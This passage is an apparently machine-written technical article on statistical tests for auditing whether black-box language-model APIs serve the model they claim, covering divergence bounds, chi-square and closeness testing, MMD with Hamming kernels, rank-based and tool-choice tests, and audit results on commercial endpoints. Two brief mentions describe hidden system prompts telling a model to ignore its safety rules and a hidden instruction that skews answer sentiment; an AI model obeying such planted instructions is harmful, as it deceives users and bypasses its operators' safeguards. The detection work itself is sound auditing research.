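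For language models, the floor is usually too low to help. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the least probable one has a probability of at most 1/128,256. Even if all tokens were equally likely, a distance of 0.01 would give a KL limit of 3.3 and no useful sample size. In practice, most tokens are far less probable, and a service that keeps only the 20 most probable tokens gives all the others a probability of zero.

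Limiting the likelihood ratio instead of the probabilities gives a better result. If Q/P always lies between m and M, Binette (2018), in *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities*, shows that the best possible limit is

KL(Q‖P) ≤ TV × (M log M/(M − 1) + m log m/(1 − m)).

The refund chatbot's KL(Q‖P) equals this limit exactly, at 0.0132. Its ratios match the pattern of the worst case in Binette's proof, with "Yes" at the lowest ratio, 0.971, "Maybe" at the highest, 3, and "No" at 1. The 1% floor would have given a looser limit of 0.077. The limit also grows slowly with M. Even if some token became a million times as probable, KL could not exceed 13.8 times the total variation distance.

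### What a large divergence proves

If a divergence is small, detection is impossible below some number of outputs. However, KL can be large even when detection is hard. For example, if a new token appears once in a million outputs, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, but a tester who waits for the token needs about 3 million outputs to keep the miss probability at 5%.

Only the reverse divergence, KL(P‖Q), gives a minimum number of outputs needed to detect the change here. This divergence is about 10⁻⁶, so by the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, detecting the change takes at least 1.66 million outputs. When tokens A and B swap, the KL divergence is infinite in both directions, and only the Hellinger bound still gives a minimum.

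Replacing the zeros with small numbers, known as pseudocounts, makes KL finite but not more informative. Price and colleagues object that this requires an arbitrary choice and has no uniform guarantee of accuracy. For the token that now appears in 1% of outputs, KL(Q‖P) is 0.036 if the tester sets its old probability to 0.0001, and 0.128, or 3.5 times as large, if the tester sets it to 10^−8. The required sample size barely depends on this choice. Raising an alarm at the token's first appearance requires 299 outputs in both cases, with a false-alarm probability of 2.9% in the first and almost zero in the second.

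A large Hellinger distance h guarantees that detection is easy, because log(1/δ)/h² outputs are always enough to keep the error rate at or below δ. Total variation (TV) gives a weaker guarantee. Since h² is at least TV²/2, a TV of 0.01 means that about 59,900 outputs are enough for 5% errors, whichever tokens changed. Any test needs at least 230 outputs, because a coupling can make the two models' batches of n outputs identical with probability 0.99^n. A tester who knows only that TV is 0.01 therefore knows only that the number of outputs needed is between 230 and about 59,900.

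KL gives a similar guarantee if the likelihood ratio is at most R. *Information Recovery from Pairwise Measurements* (2015) shows that KL(Q‖P) is then at most 2(2 + log R) times h², in the convention used here. For the chatbot, R is 3 and KL is 0.0132, so h² is at least 0.0021 and about 1,400 outputs are enough. Using the exact h² lowers this to 1,088.

*The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* (2026) shows that KL stays within a constant multiple of h² if and only if the part of KL from outputs with a likelihood ratio above 4 does too. In the pseudocount example, the new token contributes 0.01 log(0.01/c) to KL, where c is the pseudocount. This term grows without limit as c shrinks, while h² stays near 0.005.

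Support mismatch also occurs between real services. Price and colleagues compared vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, using the small model Qwen3-0.6B with identical weights. Each program kept only the 20 most probable tokens at every step. For responses of 500 tokens, the estimated total variation distance was 0.586. About half of it came from responses containing a token that one program could produce and the other had cut off. A single such response makes the empirical KL divergence infinite, however rare such responses are.

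## What if the distributions are known only through samples?

A likelihood ratio test requires knowing both P and Q. In identity testing the tester knows only P, and in closeness testing the tester knows neither. Without Q, the tester can't design the test for one particular change. The test has to detect every Q whose total variation distance from P is at least e, a threshold the tester chooses, and this takes more outputs.

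### Pearson's test

Karl Pearson published the chi-square test in 1900, and it is still the usual way to compare counts with a known distribution. Let N_i be the number of times token i appears in n outputs, and let k be the number of possible tokens. The statistic is

X² = Σ (N_i − nP_i)² / (nP_i).

If the service hasn't changed and no expected count nP_i is very small, X² averages k − 1 and has a standard deviation of about √(2k). With k = 100 tokens, it averages 99 and exceeds 123 about 5% of the time. A change raises the average by about nχ²(Q‖P), and a test that flags values above 123 detects the change 95% of the time once nχ² reaches about 57. If the change is known in advance, nχ² needs to reach only 10.8.

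Suppose 100 tokens are equally likely, and an update raises fifty of them from 1% to 1.2% and lowers the other fifty to 0.8%. The total variation distance is 0.1 and χ² is 0.04. A tester who knows which fifty tokens gained can count them as one event. Its probability rises from 50% to 60%, and detecting that change takes about 270 outputs. Pearson's test takes about 1,420, but the tester doesn't need to know which of the roughly 10^29 possible sets of fifty tokens gained.

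The extra outputs are needed because every token adds random variation to X², whether or not its probability has changed. With 1,000 tokens, nχ² has to reach about 158, and this required value grows in proportion to √k for large k. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, χ² is at least 4e², so a sample size of order √k/e² is enough when all tokens are equally likely.

No other test can do much better. Suppose the tokens are grouped into pairs, and a fair coin flip determines which token in each pair gains probability and which loses it. Averaged over the coin flips, 1 + χ² for the whole batch is at most exp(16n²e⁴/k). As with the even split of unknown direction, error rates of 5% require 1 + χ² to be at least 5.26, so n must be at least 0.32√k/e². For the 100 tokens, the minimum is 322 outputs.

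*The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives the general result that identity testing in total variation takes order √k/e² outputs for the hardest reference distribution over k outcomes. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and e = 0.1, √k/e² is about 35,800, with constant factors omitted. Learning the whole distribution to the same accuracy takes order k/e² outputs, or about 12.8 million.

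### Collisions and rare tokens

When a sample has far fewer outputs than there are possible tokens, most tokens never appear, but a test can still count collisions, which are pairs of outputs with the same token. If all k tokens are equally likely under P, two outputs from Q collide with probability (1 + χ²(Q‖P))/k. The number of pairs among n outputs grows as n², so collisions start to appear when n is near √k.

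For example, suppose a service that used to pick uniformly from 128,256 tokens now picks uniformly from only half of them. In 2,000 outputs, the expected number of collisions rises from 15.6 to 31.2. Raising the alarm at 23 or more collisions keeps the false-alarm and missed-change rates near 5%, even though more than 98% of the vocabulary never appears in the sample.

When some tokens are much rarer than others, Pearson's statistic is unreliable. Suppose P includes 1,000 tokens that each have a probability of one in a million, and the tester collects 1,000 outputs. A rare token that appears once adds about 998 to X². Two such appearances push X² past its usual 5% threshold, and this happens in 26% of batches from an unchanged service. Merging the rare tokens into one category prevents these false alarms, but it hides any change among them.

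Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, fix this by subtracting the actual count from each squared difference:

(N_i − nP_i)² − N_i

A rare token that appears once now contributes almost nothing before the division by nP_i and about −2 after it. A rare token adds a large amount only if it repeats, which happens in about one batch in 2,000 in this example. The sum of the terms after division has a mean of exactly nχ²(Q‖P) if the number of outputs follows a Poisson distribution, a standard simplification that makes the token counts independent.

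Dividing by P_i still gives rare tokens too much weight. Valiant and Valiant consider a distribution in which two tokens have probability 1/4 each and many rare tokens share the other half. If the two common tokens move to 1/8 and 3/8, a tester who knows to look for this change needs about 80 outputs. The table gives approximate sample sizes for a tester who does not know where the change is, with 64,128 rare tokens and 5% error rates.

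| Statistic | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| Pearson's | about 20,000 |
| Corrected count, divided by P_i | about 9,500 |
| Corrected count, divided by P_i^(2/3) | about 400 |

Valiant and Valiant had no simple intuition for the exponent 2/3. Their reasoning about the test had suggested 1/2, and their reasoning about its limits had suggested 3/4. They found the correct value by balancing the two.

### Why concentrated distributions need fewer outputs

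The rate √k/e² describes the worst case, a uniform reference distribution. Valiant and Valiant's test adapts to the actual P, and they prove that no test can do better on any P, up to constant factors in n and e. The required number of outputs is of order

max(1/e, ‖P*‖/e²), where ‖P*‖ = (Σ P*(x)^(2/3))^(3/2).

Here P* is P with its most probable token removed, along with its least probable tokens up to a total probability of order e. The table gives the same norm for four distributions over the 128,256 tokens, with no tokens removed.

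| Reference distribution | Norm |
|---|---|
| All tokens equally likely | 358 |
| Probability proportional to 1/rank | 147 |
| One token at 99%, the rest sharing 1% equally | 6.1 |
| Refund chatbot (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) | 1.4 |

For the uniform distribution the norm is √k, which gives the worst-case rate again. For the chatbot, the size of the vocabulary hardly matters.

The removals further reduce the number of outputs a tester needs because they leave few ways for a change to go undetected. Probabilities sum to 1, so whatever the top token loses, the other tokens gain. In the third row, a change of 0.1 that lowers the top token to 89% raises the rest from 1% to 11%, which a tester can detect in fewer than 60 outputs. A change among the rarest tokens would also be detectable, since it would have to multiply their combined probability.

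Chauvin and colleagues point out that testing the first token is a standard multinomial problem, but that general results don't account for the tester's ability to design prompts. At low temperature, a border input leaves only a few tokens with any probability, so a tester who uses one has in effect chosen a small k.

A tester can't collect enough samples to compare distributions over whole responses. The number needed grows at least in proportion to √k, which is about 10^638 for responses of 250 tokens. Price and colleagues cite the same square-root lower bound for binary strings as a reason to give testers more than plain samples.

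### When the reference is also a sample

Closeness testing takes n outputs from the old service and n from the new one, where n is of order

k^(2/3)/e^(4/3) + √k/e².

For 128,256 tokens and e = 0.1, the two terms are about 54,800 and 35,800, for a total of 90,600 outputs per batch, again without constants. The first term is larger only if k is greater than 1/e⁴. At e = 0.01 the total is about 4.8 million, compared with 3.6 million for identity testing, so knowing P saves relatively little when the change is small.

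Not knowing P makes changes harder to detect because the tester can't tell which tokens are common. Suppose 2,500 common tokens share half the probability and 60,000 rare tokens share the other half. An update then replaces all the rare tokens with 60,000 different ones, which makes the total variation distance 0.5. A tester who knows P would notice almost immediately, because the new tokens have probability zero under P. A tester who doesn't know P could collect 2,500 outputs from each service and count matches between the batches. The common tokens produce about 625 matches, with a standard deviation of about 35, so it is hard to detect the loss of the roughly 26 matches that the rare tokens would have added. To discount the common tokens, the tester first has to see enough repetitions to identify them.

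Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, analyze a statistic that compares the old count X_i of each token with its new count Y_i:

Z = Σ ((X_i − Y_i)² − X_i − Y_i) / (X_i + Y_i)

Z omits tokens that appear in neither batch. A token that appears only once contributes zero. One that appears twice in the same batch contributes +1, and one that appears once in each batch contributes −1. If nothing has changed, the last two cases are equally likely, and Z averages zero. After a change, Z averages close to n times Σ (P − Q)²/(P + Q) for common tokens, a sum that always lies between 2h² and 4h². For rare tokens, it averages close to n²/2 times the sum of (P − Q)².

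The proof that this test attains the optimal rate uses a constant of 10^10, so it doesn't help in planning a sample size. In practice, a tester can find the threshold by pooling the two batches, splitting them at random many times, and computing Z for each split.

### Which distances a test can separate

Two services that run the same weights can differ slightly, so a tester may want to accept any Q close to P and reject any Q far from it. Daskalakis and colleagues worked out how many outputs this takes when "close" and "far" may be defined by different distances. In the table, e is the distance used to define "far", which is either the total variation distance or the Hellinger distance h (the square root of h²). The k/log k entries are for constant e.

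| "Close" means | Identity testing, far in TV or Hellinger | Closeness testing, far in TV | Closeness testing, far in Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = Q | √k/e² | k^(2/3)/e^(4/3) + √k/e² | smaller of k^(3/4)/e² and k^(2/3)/e^(8/3) |
| Small χ² | √k/e² | k/log k | k/log k |
| Small KL, Hellinger or TV | k/log k | k/log k | k/log k |

For Llama 3's vocabulary, √k is 358 and k/log k is about 10,900.

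No test works when "far" means a large KL or chi-square divergence. A new token, however rare, makes KL(Q‖P) infinite. But if its probability is 0.05/n and nothing else has changed, at least 95% of batches of n outputs don't contain it and look just like batches from P. Whatever n the tester picks, some Q with infinite divergence is almost undetectable. Chi-square is at least as large as KL, so the same problem applies to it. Daskalakis and colleagues mention an exception for uniform P, where every token has a known minimum probability and order √k outputs are enough for KL.

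Hellinger distance is a more useful definition of "far". Detecting a known change took order 1/h² samples, and identity testing against every change with at least that h² takes order √k/h². For the new token that appears in 1% of outputs, h² is 0.005, so √k/h² is about 71,600 with the full vocabulary, while closeness testing takes order 1.4 million samples. Not knowing P increases the sample size much more here than for total variation, because a tester without P can't distinguish a new token from one that was always rare.

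Identity testing can tolerate a small χ² without extra samples because the corrected statistic has mean nχ²(Q‖P). If χ² is at most h₀², the mean is at most nh₀². If the squared Hellinger distance is at least h₀², χ² is at least 2h₀² and the mean is at least 2nh₀². A threshold between nh₀² and 2nh₀² therefore separates the two cases.

KL is close to χ²/2 for small changes, so Daskalakis and colleagues found it "a bit surprising" that tolerating a small KL takes so many more samples than tolerating a small χ². The approximation fails when a few tokens become much more likely. Suppose all 128,256 tokens are equally likely. The table compares a fault that sends 0.1% of answers to a single token with an update that makes half the tokens 20% more likely and the other half 20% less likely.

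| Change | TV | KL(Q‖P) | χ²(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of answers go to one token | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.128 |
| Every token moves by 20% | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.040 |

A tester would probably want to accept the fault and reject the update. A chi-square statistic ranks them the other way around.

In closeness testing, tolerating even a small χ² takes many samples. Daskalakis and colleagues prove this by mixing outputs from the two services. The tester draws two-thirds of one new batch from the first service and one-third from the second, then reverses the proportions for another batch. No token is more than twice as likely under one mixed distribution as under the other, which limits χ² to 12 times h². A test that could tolerate a small χ² with few samples could therefore also tolerate a small Hellinger distance with few samples, which is impossible. The proof doesn't carry over to identity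 testing, because the tester would have to know the mixed reference distribution exactly, and it depends on the unknown Q.

When "far" means a total variation distance of e, both kinds of testing can accept any Q within a Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of (P − Q)²) of order e/√k without needing more samples. If Euclidean distance instead defines "far", the sample size is of order 1/e², whatever the vocabulary. But with a large vocabulary, this distance can be tiny even between distributions that have no tokens in common. For example, it is only 0.0056 between two uniform distributions over opposite halves of 128,256 tokens. Kernel tests, which use the maximum mean discrepancy, generalize Euclidean distance by taking the similarity between outputs into account.

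### How the cost of tolerance grows

The classification compares only no tolerance with a tolerance proportional to the distance the test must detect. Canonne and colleagues fill in the range between. If the test must accept any Q within total variation distance e₁ and reject any Q beyond e₂, identity testing takes order

√k/e₂² + (k/log k) × max(e₁/e₂², (e₁/e₂²)²).

This is a lower bound, and their algorithm matches it except that k replaces k/log k. For 128,256 tokens and e₂ = 0.1, leaving out constants, the two formulas give:

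| Tolerated distance e₁ | Lower bound | Their algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,800 | 35,800 |
| 0.001 | 36,900 | 48,600 |
| 0.01 | 46,700 | 164,000 |
| 0.05 | 308,000 | 3.2 million |

The number of extra samples needed for tolerance depends on e₁/e₂² rather than on the ratio e₁/e₂. Halving both distances leaves the ratio unchanged but doubles e₁/e₂², so the largest term in the sample count can quadruple. Closeness testing has the same extra term for tolerance.

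Any test that uses n outputs tolerates a distance well below 1/n, because such a change rarely affects even one output in the batch. Canonne and colleagues show that a test can tolerate much more without increasing the order of the sample size, up to the smaller of 1/√k and e₂/k^(1/4), which is about 0.003 here. Their algorithm achieves whatever tolerance the number of outputs allows, without needing e₁ as an input.

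### Why estimated divergences are too large

A monitoring dashboard might show an estimated divergence instead of a verdict on whether the distribution changed. The simplest estimate, the plug-in estimate, uses the observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities in the divergence formula. For TV, KL and the other divergences used here, this estimate is too high on average, because each divergence is a convex function of the pair (P, Q) and the observed frequencies average to the true probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the estimates is then at least the true divergence.

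The Jensen-Shannon divergence is popular for this purpose because it is symmetric and never infinite. It compares both distributions with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

If P = Q and every token appears several times, the plug-in estimate from two batches of n outputs averages about (k − 1)/(4n). For KL with a known P, the average is about (k − 1)/(2n). The table uses the earlier example of 100 equally likely tokens whose probabilities each change by 20%, with 1,000 outputs per batch.

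| Measure | True value after the change | Average estimate with no change |
|---|---|---|
| TV, two batches | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| KL(Q‖P), P known | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| JSD, two batches | 0.005 | 0.025 |

All three estimates for an unchanged service are larger than the true distance to the changed one. Subtracting the expected bias helps when each token appears several times, but not when most tokens never appear. Two batches of 1,000 outputs from the same uniform distribution over 128,256 tokens have an estimated JSD of about 99% of the maximum, because they share only about eight tokens.

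A biased estimate can still serve as a test statistic if the tester compares it with values from an unchanged service. Using it to measure the distance itself requires more data. Estimating TV to a constant accuracy takes on the order of k/log k outputs, as many as a strongly tolerant test needs, because a tester can make a tolerant test by applying a threshold to an accurate estimate. Price and colleagues note that no finite number of samples is enough to estimate KL in general, because the tester would have to find every output that only one of the distributions can produce.

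### What a Jensen-Shannon value implies about sample size

Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, ask how many outputs are enough to identify the source when the JSD is known to be d. They measure d in bits, so that it runs from 0 to 1. A likelihood ratio test has an average error of at most δ if

n ≥ log(1/δ) / (d log 2).

The proof shows that h² is at least d log 2, which is the JSD in natural units. The earlier Hellinger limit, log(1/δ)/h², is therefore never worse than the JSD bound. For the new token at 1%, the JSD bound gives 862 outputs and the Hellinger limit gives about 600.

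The second bound is for a method that takes less computation, turning each output into a vote for P or Q and following the majority. This bound is n ≥ 2 log(1/δ)/d², which grows much faster than the first as d shrinks. In the swap of tokens A and B, each at 1%, d is 0.01, and the two bounds give 433 and about 59,900 outputs. The actual requirements are 230 and about 27,000. Voting needs many more outputs because 99% of them contain neither token, and their random votes hide the few informative ones.

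The proof of the majority bound treats the votes as independent with a single error probability, which requires a vote to be wrong equally often under P and Q. The refund chatbot does not meet this condition, because only "Maybe" favors Q and it appears in 3% of outputs after the change. Even if every "No" also counted as a vote for Q, only 32% of votes would favor Q, so with more outputs the majority would almost always miss the change. Requiring fewer votes for an alarm solves the problem, but to choose that number the tester has to know how often each vote occurs under P and Q. Both bounds also assume known distributions, so they do not give a sample size for a tester who has to estimate the JSD from outputs.

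## Which distances do black-box tests on generated text use, and how well do they work?

A tester who sees only a service's text has to compare distributions of responses, because even at temperature zero the responses may not match those of a trusted copy of the model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B at temperature zero on 100 prompts, and the services' outputs never exactly matched those from their own copies. They attribute the mismatches to nondeterministic computation and differences between providers' software. There are far too many possible responses to count how often each one occurs, so practical tests reduce each response to features and measure the distance between the feature distributions. By the data-processing property, such a test can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of those features unchanged.

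### Maximum mean discrepancy, step by step

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two outputs are. Every kernel corresponds to some way of turning an output x into a feature vector φ(x), so that k(x, y) is the dot product of φ(x) and φ(y). Averaging the feature vectors under P gives one point and averaging them under Q gives another. MMD is the distance between the two points, and multiplying out its square gives

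MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent outputs from P, and y and y′ are independent outputs from Q. The tester never needs the feature vectors themselves. It is enough to know whether outputs resemble others from the same distribution more than they resemble outputs from the other one.

The simplest kernel equals 1 if two outputs are identical and 0 if they are not. Its features are one yes/no indicator per possible output, and their averages are the probabilities, so

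MMD² = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²,

the squared Euclidean distance. Take the refund chatbot, which moved from (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) to (0.68, 0.29, 0.03). Two old answers agree with probability 0.5742, two new ones with probability 0.5474, and an old and a new one with probability 0.5604. MMD² is therefore 0.5742 + 0.5474 − 2 × 0.5604 = 0.0008, which is also 0.02² + 0.02².

To estimate MMD² from two batches, the tester replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of outputs, leaving out pairs of an output with itself. An output always matches itself, so including these pairs would inflate the estimate. With 100 chatbot answers per batch, they would add about 0.0088, eleven times the true value. Without them, the estimate is correct on average, although a single estimate can be negative.

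The test sets its alarm threshold by shuffling outputs between the two batches, as in closeness testing, and recomputing the estimate after each of perhaps 1,000 random shuffles. If P = Q, shuffling doesn't change the estimate's distribution, so the original estimate should be typical of the shuffled ones. The test raises an alarm if the original is larger than 95% of them. This keeps the false-alarm probability at about 5% for any P, as long as the outputs are independent. A tester who can run the reference model can instead set the threshold by drawing many fresh pairs of batches from P, as Gao and colleagues did for their main results.

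### What the kernel leaves out

Squared Euclidean distance is more sensitive to changes concentrated on a few outputs. If one token gains 0.1 in probability and another loses 0.1, the total variation distance is 0.1 and MMD² is 0.02. If the same total variation is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens, each probability moves by only 0.00002 and MMD² is 0.000004, 5,000 times smaller. Starting from the same reference distribution, a test with the equality kernel would need thousands of times as many outputs to detect the second change. The kernel also doesn't account for how rare an output used to be. "Yes" and "Maybe" each contribute 0.0004 to the chatbot's MMD², whereas "Maybe" contributes 70 times as much as "Yes" to chi-square.

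For long responses, the equality kernel is almost useless because two responses are almost never identical. Gao and colleagues therefore use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. With this kernel, MMD² is the sum, over all positions, of the squared Euclidean distance between the old and new token frequencies at that position. Individual tokens repeat often even when whole responses don't, so even a small sample can contain evidence of a change.

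The Hamming kernel ignores how tokens combine. Suppose a model used to answer "Paris, France" half the time and "Berlin, Germany" the other half, and now answers "Paris, Germany" or "Berlin, France" equally often. The total variation distance is 1, but each word is as frequent at its position as before, so the Hamming MMD is zero and no number of samples will reveal the change. A kernel that counts all shared substrings can detect such changes, but it is slow to compute and needed more outputs in the experiments.

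### Model Equality Testing on known changes

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 random Wikipedia excerpts in five languages, using up to 50 tokens per answer at temperature 1. They compared the published model at full 32-bit precision with altered versions that stored the weights with 16, 8 or 4 bits, or added a watermark, which biases the choice of tokens so that a provider can recognize its own text. With 250 outputs on each side, an average of 10 per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% at a false-alarm probability of 5%.

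The median conceals large differences between models. The table gives the power for some of them at the same sample size.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

A test that raised alarms at random would have a power of 5%, so the Hamming test practically failed on 8-bit Gemma. The choice of kernel still mattered a great deal. On one set of prompts, the Hamming test had a power of 100%, 93% and 79% against the three changes, while the equality kernel had 4%, 5% and 4%. Longer answers widen this gap. Tests that count whole responses gain a little power as the answers grow from one token to five, then lose most of their power as the answers get longer still.

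The 16-bit versions were the exception. The Hamming test had low power against them, and its power rose slowly with more samples, while the tests that count whole responses eventually detected them every time. Gao and colleagues conclude that going from 32 to 16 bits changes the outputs in ways the Hamming kernel hardly captures.

The test detected larger changes easily. It had at least 97% power to detect a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. After Llama-3 8B had trained for one pass over 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. To compare models with different vocabularies, Gao and colleagues matched characters instead of tokens. The test then had 100% power to detect replacement by a model from another family, and 53% to 100% power for swaps among four Llama models.

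### Eleven of 31 commercial endpoints

In the summer of 2024, the same group tested 31 endpoints at nine providers, each serving one of four Llama models. An endpoint could match either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights. Each test had a false-alarm probability of 1%, and an endpoint failed if at least five of ten repeated tests rejected it. Eleven failed: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Each test cost at most $1.

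Two of the eleven failed narrowly, as 58% and 59% of the tests rejected them, and one endpoint at Replicate passed with 48%. A pass is also weak evidence that a model is running at full precision. When Gao and colleagues ran the same procedure on known 8-bit copies of the two 8B models, the tests rejected them 0% and 12% of the time.

Since MMD is a distance, the audit also measures the size of each deviation. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B had an MMD² of 0.03 from the reference, which is about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. But distance is only a rough guide to quality. On a set of programming problems, it accounted for 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two versions of a model. Some pairs were far apart but almost equally accurate, because both versions got nearly everything wrong in different ways.

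### Small and partial substitutions

Cai and colleagues evaluated the Hamming test against a provider that wants to avoid detection. When 8-bit copies replaced the smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. The test did better on 70B models when every output came from the 8-bit copy, but its power fell to about 5% when only 20% of outputs did.

Like chi-square, MMD² shrinks with the square of the share of outputs affected, so a change that affects 20% of outputs produces 4% of the MMD² it would produce if it affected all of them. When the change is small, the estimate's random error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of outputs, so the test needs about 25 times as many outputs to detect it.

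Learning the features with a neural network did not help. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the output of original models from that of quantized versions, using 10,000 training texts per version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Earlier work they cite reports about 98% accuracy when the same kind of classifier is used to distinguish different models. The best possible accuracy on a single text is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, so a result near 50% means either that TV is small or that the classifier missed the difference.

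### Ranking each answer against the reference model

A tester who can run the reference model also has its probabilities, which the Hamming test doesn't use. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use them to score answers in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. They rank all possible next tokens by probability under the reference model, with the most probable token at rank 1. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.

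For each of n prompts, the tester gets one answer from the service and 100 from the reference model. Let r be the share of the reference answers that score lower than the service's answer, with ties broken at random. If the service runs the reference model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, up to a small rounding effect. The tester sorts the n values and computes the Cramér-von Mises statistic

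ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²,

where r_(i) is the i-th smallest value. The sum compares the sorted values with evenly spaced ones. For an unchanged service ω² averages 1/6, and it exceeds 0.46 about 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with a character-level Hamming MMD test and with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the same log-rank scores. Each test used 100 of the service's answers to prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, sampled at temperature 0.5 with up to 30 tokens each. The table gives each test's power, averaged over shares of substituted answers from 0 to 100%. A test that only raised random false alarms would score 0.05.

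| Substitute | Rank test | MMD | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Even if every substituted answer ranked above all the reference answers, the rank test's average power would not reach 1 here. At a substituted share q, ω² would average about 1/6 + nq²/3. With n = 100, that average reaches the threshold at a share of about 9%, so the average power can't be much above 0.9. The rank test came close to this limit on hidden system prompts with instructions to ignore the model's safety rules, where its average power was between 0.86 and 0.90. MMD's was between 0.75 and 0.82.

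Some of the rank test's advantage over MMD may come from the setup. Both tests made the same number of requests to the service, but the rank test used 10,000 reference answers and 100 prompts, while the MMD test used only 10 prompts. Gao and colleagues found that more reference samples and more prompts both raise the power of MMD. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was at a disadvantage because it treats the two batches as independent. Both batches come from the same prompts, which makes them more alike than independent batches would be. The test's false-alarm rate on unchanged models was at most 0.4%, far below the intended 5%.

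Averaging log ranks also discards information. A two-token answer with ranks 1 and 4 gets the same score as one with ranks 2 and 2, so the test cannot detect a change that only replaces one with the other. Pooling the prompts can also hide changes. If an update pushes r into the upper half of its range on half the prompts and into the lower half on the others, the pooled values can remain uniform.

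On real services, the rank test and MMD mostly agreed. The exception was Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, which MMD flagged every time and the rank test flagged only 19% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that the service was dropping a space at the start of each answer. This shifted every later character by one position, which affected MMD because its Hamming kernel compares texts position by position. After they restored the space, MMD flagged the service 21% of the time.

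### Tone, vocabulary and sentiment

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses features that people can interpret. It scores each text for sentiment, variety of vocabulary, and categories in a dictionary of 6,400 words, word stems and emoticons, including measures of analytic style and emotional tone. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares each feature's old and new distributions. The test's distance is the largest difference, over all thresholds t, between the shares of old and new texts that score at most t.

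For two batches of 2,000 texts, this difference has to exceed about 0.043 to raise an alarm at a 5% false-alarm probability. The true difference can't exceed the total variation distance, so at this sample size the test would usually miss a change with a total variation distance of 0.01, whichever feature the tester picks.

Testing more features makes a false alarm more likely. Dima and colleagues therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate among the tests. With ten features, each test is allowed a 0.5% rate, and the required difference rises to about 0.055. They also use Fisher's method to combine the features' p-values. A p-value is the probability that an unchanged service would give a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Fisher's method adds up −2 log p over all features and compares the sum with a chi-square distribution.

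Fisher's method assumes that the features are independent, but two measures of sentiment on the same texts are not. In the extreme case of two identical features, a nominal 5% test raises false alarms 9.3% of the time. Shuffling the texts between batches would avoid this problem, because each text's features stay together.

Dima and colleagues had each of five OpenAI models write 2,000 fictional reviews, along with news stories and tweets. They report that the features can distinguish between the models. The models ranged from text-ada-001, the least capable, to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so the result is weak evidence that the features can detect quantization. The method is well suited to detecting an attack they describe, in which a hidden instruction makes the answers more positive or negative overall while each one still looks normal. It would miss an update that puts wrong dates into news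 stories without changing their tone or vocabulary. Testing features one at a time also misses changes in how they vary together.

### Which tool does the model pick?

The equality kernel becomes usable again when the number of possible answers is limited. Border-input tests limit the answer to a single token, and they cost far less than MMD in Chauvin and colleagues' comparison. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits the answer to a choice of tools, which are outside programs a model can call, such as a calendar or an email service. Each of its 20 templates makes a neutral request and offers several tools that could all do the job, in random order. The tester queries the model 50 times per template and records which tool it picks, with separate categories for malformed calls and no call.

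The kernel equals 1 if two calls come from the same template and pick the same option. The test statistic is the squared Euclidean distance between the two sets of frequencies. It is a sum with one term per template, so the tester can see on which templates the behavior changed. The test shuffles calls within each template. The statistic includes the self-pairs that the unbiased estimate leaves out, but the values computed after shuffling include them too.

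Wang and colleagues ran Model Equality Testing, the rank test and their own method on 36 open-weight models. All three methods distinguished the models in all 630 pairs of different models. When each model was compared with itself, the rank test raised two false alarms and the others raised none. A test with a 5% false-alarm probability should raise about two in 36 comparisons, so these counts don't show which method is better.

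When Wang and colleagues added system prompts to five models without changing the weights, the tool test raised an alarm in 7% of cases, the rank test in 53% and Model Equality Testing in 67%. Wang and colleagues count these as false alarms because the model is the same, but the output distribution had changed, so a tester who cares about the answers users receive would want many of them. The tool test is designed not to detect changes that affect the text but not the choice of tool, such as a system prompt that shortens answers.

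### Five multiple-choice questions

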